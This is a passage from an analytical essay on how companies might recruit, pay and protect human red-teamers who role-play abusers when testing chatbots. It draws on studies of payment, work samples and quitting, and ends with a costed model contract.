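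Small changes in pay will probably not filter anyone out. For *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?*, Zhong, Deck and Henderson (2025) emailed 1,734 potential participants, mostly business students, and offered them randomly chosen amounts between $5 and $15 to attend a half-hour study. Their estimates suggest that tripling the payment raised registrations by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. At a second university, 12 of 100 students registered when offered $7 and 16 of 100 when offered $15. Offers of up to $100, made to 96 people, had at most a marginal effect.

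These samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Zhong and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a rise in registrations from 6% to 7% would take more than 15,000 people. A half-hour study is also very different from a month of violent role-play, and the students in the Cologne gambling experiment responded strongly to payment. But these studies provide no evidence that a recruiter could find the right people by adjusting the fee.

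### Paying people who leave or fall ill

The timing of pay matters as well as the amount. Suppose a six-week contract is worth $12,000, and a tester realises after three weeks that the work is hurting her. If the company pays only on completion, leaving costs her the full $12,000. If it pays weekly, leaving costs her the remaining $6,000. If it guarantees the remaining pay, leaving costs her nothing, but some people would then sign up intending to leave on the first day. A better guarantee would let her move, at the same wage, to tests that don't involve disturbing content. She could then stop the harmful work without losing money, and the company would still get three weeks of useful testing.

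Insurance against later harm weakens vulnerable people's reason to decline. In the participation model with a benefit of 8, insurance that covered half of each person's harm would raise the share who apply from 34% to 88%, and applicants' average harm from 6.6 to 9.3. Applicants would bear only about 4.6 of that harm themselves, so the typical recruit would be more vulnerable than without insurance, but still better off.

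That is a reason to combine insurance with other safeguards rather than to leave people uninsured. A company that pays for the harm also has a reason to reduce it. According to *When money talks*, European Union countries must offer systematic compensation for injuries in research, while the United States has no such rule. *Payment in challenge studies* surveyed 264 members of the public and 36 experts about trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Of the public respondents, 92% supported paying people for the risk, with extra compensation for any actual harm, but only 28% of the experts did. More of the experts (46%) supported compensating harm without paying for risk.

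Psychological harm is hard to insure because someone has to decide whether the work caused it. A simple alternative is to pay for a fixed number of therapy sessions during the contract and for a year afterwards, without asking for proof. A tester could then get help before a dispute over the cause was settled, though this would not replace earnings lost to a serious illness.

### Trying the work first

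An applicant learns more about her own reactions from a few hours of the work than from a description of it. In the participation model, a frightening advert that makes everyone expect 2 more units of harm reduces the share who apply from 34% to 21%, and their average harm from 6.6 to 5.6. A sample task that reduces the typical error in people's estimates of their own harm from 3 units to 1 also lowers average harm to 5.6, but 31% of people still want the job. More people remain interested after the sample because it helps them tell whether they are resilient or vulnerable, whereas the advert deters both groups.

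Sample tasks have influenced real decisions about jobs. Between 1973 and 1975, British clothing factories gave applicants for sewing machinist jobs a short lesson and test, then invited them to start work whatever their grade. Of those with the top grade, 91% accepted, and the share fell with each grade to 23% of those with the lowest. The applicants seem to have based their decisions on how well they thought they had done.

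A work sample can show within an hour that someone sews badly, but it may not show so quickly that violent text is harming them. A good tester can also be easily hurt, so an abuse survivor might find that she is good at the work and accept for that reason. The company should therefore ask her to consider separately how well she did and how she felt that night. It should pay her for the sample even if she stops halfway, and let her keep how she felt private, since she might otherwise pretend to be fine.

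A delay before a volunteer commits would give a bad reaction time to appear, but waiting also drives people away for other reasons. *Time lags between selection procedures and their effect on applicant attrition* followed 2,235 applicants for operators' jobs at two petrochemical plants. White applicants dropped out most and Black applicants least, whether the wait between test and interview was short or long. One possible explanation is that some groups had better alternatives. If so, a long delay would favour people with the fewest other options, who would also find it hardest to leave later. A week is probably long enough to notice lost sleep, and paying applicants for that week would help those who need money soon.

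People can decline part of a job if they choose their own topics, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. An abuse survivor could refuse to play an abuser and test the model on chemistry instead. However, she may choose abuse because it matters to her. And if many testers skip the worst material, the few who never refuse will get all of it. A manager can limit that by capping each person's hours on any one topic.

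### Making it possible to leave

A tester may stay because she fears that leaving would hurt her career. The company can largely remove this fear by promising everyone the same factual reference, keeping early leavers eligible for future contracts, and not telling colleagues why someone changed tasks.

The pressure that comes from a mission is harder to remove. Suppose another week pays $2,000 but would do a tester $3,500 worth of harm. If she weighs only the pay against the harm, she leaves. If she also values protecting users at $2,000 a week, she stays. That may be the right choice by her own values, but only if nobody else would do the tests. If a replacement would achieve 90% as much, her staying adds only $200 worth of protection, and she should leave. A recruiter who has told her that users depend on her has made it harder for her to see this.

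Leaving can also feel like betraying the cause, or the friends who joined for it. In Uganda, the more prosocial health promoters stayed longer, which was good for the charity and probably for the villages. In hazardous work, the same loyalty could expose volunteers to harm for weeks longer.

Yet a sense of purpose might also make the work easier to bear. Pendse and colleagues recommend that organisations present red-teaming as part of a larger mission to protect people, and suggest telling testers which safety features their work led to. They cite research in which content moderators felt best about their jobs when they knew they had helped someone. A company could get much of this benefit by reporting what testers have already achieved, without saying that people will suffer if the testers stop. It could also train a reserve tester, so it can truthfully tell anyone who wants to leave that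 the work will continue.

### Making the work less harmful

If the work did less harm to the people doing it, it would matter less who volunteered. Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other occupations. Actors use routines to leave a role behind after a performance, because some have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or confused a character's thoughts with their own. A red-teamer could likewise think of the malicious user as a separate person, and use a different alias and computer profile for attacks. Testers could also meet to discuss how they felt when an attack succeeded, and learn that others feel guilty too.

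The proposal for varied assignments comes from social work, where researchers recommended mixed caseloads to prevent compassion fatigue, the loss of sympathy that can come from constant exposure to other people's suffering. Varied assignments would also reduce the hours a tester spends on abusive role-play. Secure employment would help by providing health insurance and making it safer to complain. Pendse and colleagues point to the American actors' union as a model for people on short contracts. Its members can qualify for health cover by earning about $27,540 or working enough days.

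These suggestions are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers. The most relevant data they cite come from a survey of content moderators. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used counselling were not. Neither result shows what helped, because distress may affect whom people talk to. Some moderators prefer to leave work at work, so group discussions should probably be voluntary.

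Automated testing removes some of the exposure, but Pendse and colleagues warn that it could leave people with the strangest and most disturbing material, because automated attackers may handle that least well. Suppose ten people each read 100 conversations a week, 10 of them disturbing. Software then takes over most of the reading and leaves 100 conversations a week in total, 40 of them disturbing. Total exposure to disturbing conversations has fallen by 60%. If all ten people share the remaining work equally, each sees four disturbing conversations a week instead of ten, but if the company keeps only one reader, that person sees all 40.

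### A six-week contract

Suppose a company wants ten people to test a chatbot for six weeks, 25 hours a week, partly by playing abusers. It could make the following offer, in which the amounts are illustrative. The last column shows whether researchers have tested each term in some form or whether it rests on reasoning or analogy.

| Term | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The advert states the topics, the weekly hours of role-play and the known effects, without daring anyone to apply | Applicants can judge the job without taking the warning as a challenge | Experiments on previews in other jobs, mostly measuring quitting |
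| Each shortlisted applicant talks for an hour with a former tester who has no stake in the hiring and may speak freely | A former tester is more credible than a recruiter | The bank experiment, in which a serving teller worked better than a brochure |
| Four-hour sample for $320, paid in full even if the applicant stops | She learns how she reacts, and stopping costs her nothing | The sewing tests, which concerned skill rather than distress |
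| A week to decide, with $400 for everyone who receives an offer | A bad reaction has time to appear, and people short of money can afford to wait | Reasoning |
| $80 an hour for every topic, paid weekly, with no completion bonus | Nobody earns more by accepting worse material or staying too long | Reasoning |
| Testers can drop any topic without explanation | Someone can avoid the material most likely to hurt her | Anthropic's 2022 study used a similar rule but did not test it |
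| Testers can move to neutral work at the same wage, or leave with an extra day's pay for each day worked, up to ten | Leaving is affordable, but signing up just to quit earns little | Reasoning |
| The same factual reference for everyone, and two trained reserves | Leaving does not damage a tester's career or stop the work | Reasoning |
| No more than two hours of role-play a day, mixed with other tests, with a separate alias and voluntary group discussions | Exposure is lower, and the role is easier to leave behind | Analogy with other occupations |
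| Up to 20 sessions with an independent therapist, during the contract or in the following year | Testers can get help with delayed harm without proving its cause | Reasoning |

The wages come to $120,000. If 20 people try the sample and 12 receive offers, the conversations, samples and waiting week cost about $12,800, including $80 an hour for the former testers. If two people leave with the maximum extra pay and two use all their therapy at $160 a session, that adds $14,400. The protections would then cost about 23% of the wage bill. This excludes the cost of the reserves, whom the company could employ on neutral tests in the meantime.

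The offer would not deter someone who wants access to dangerous material, so the company would still have to vet applicants for any work involving it. It might not deter the abuse survivor either. She could talk to a former tester, try the role-play, sleep well all week, accept, and then become ill in the fourth week. By then she would have spent at most 40 hours playing an abuser, and she could stop the next morning without losing any pay.
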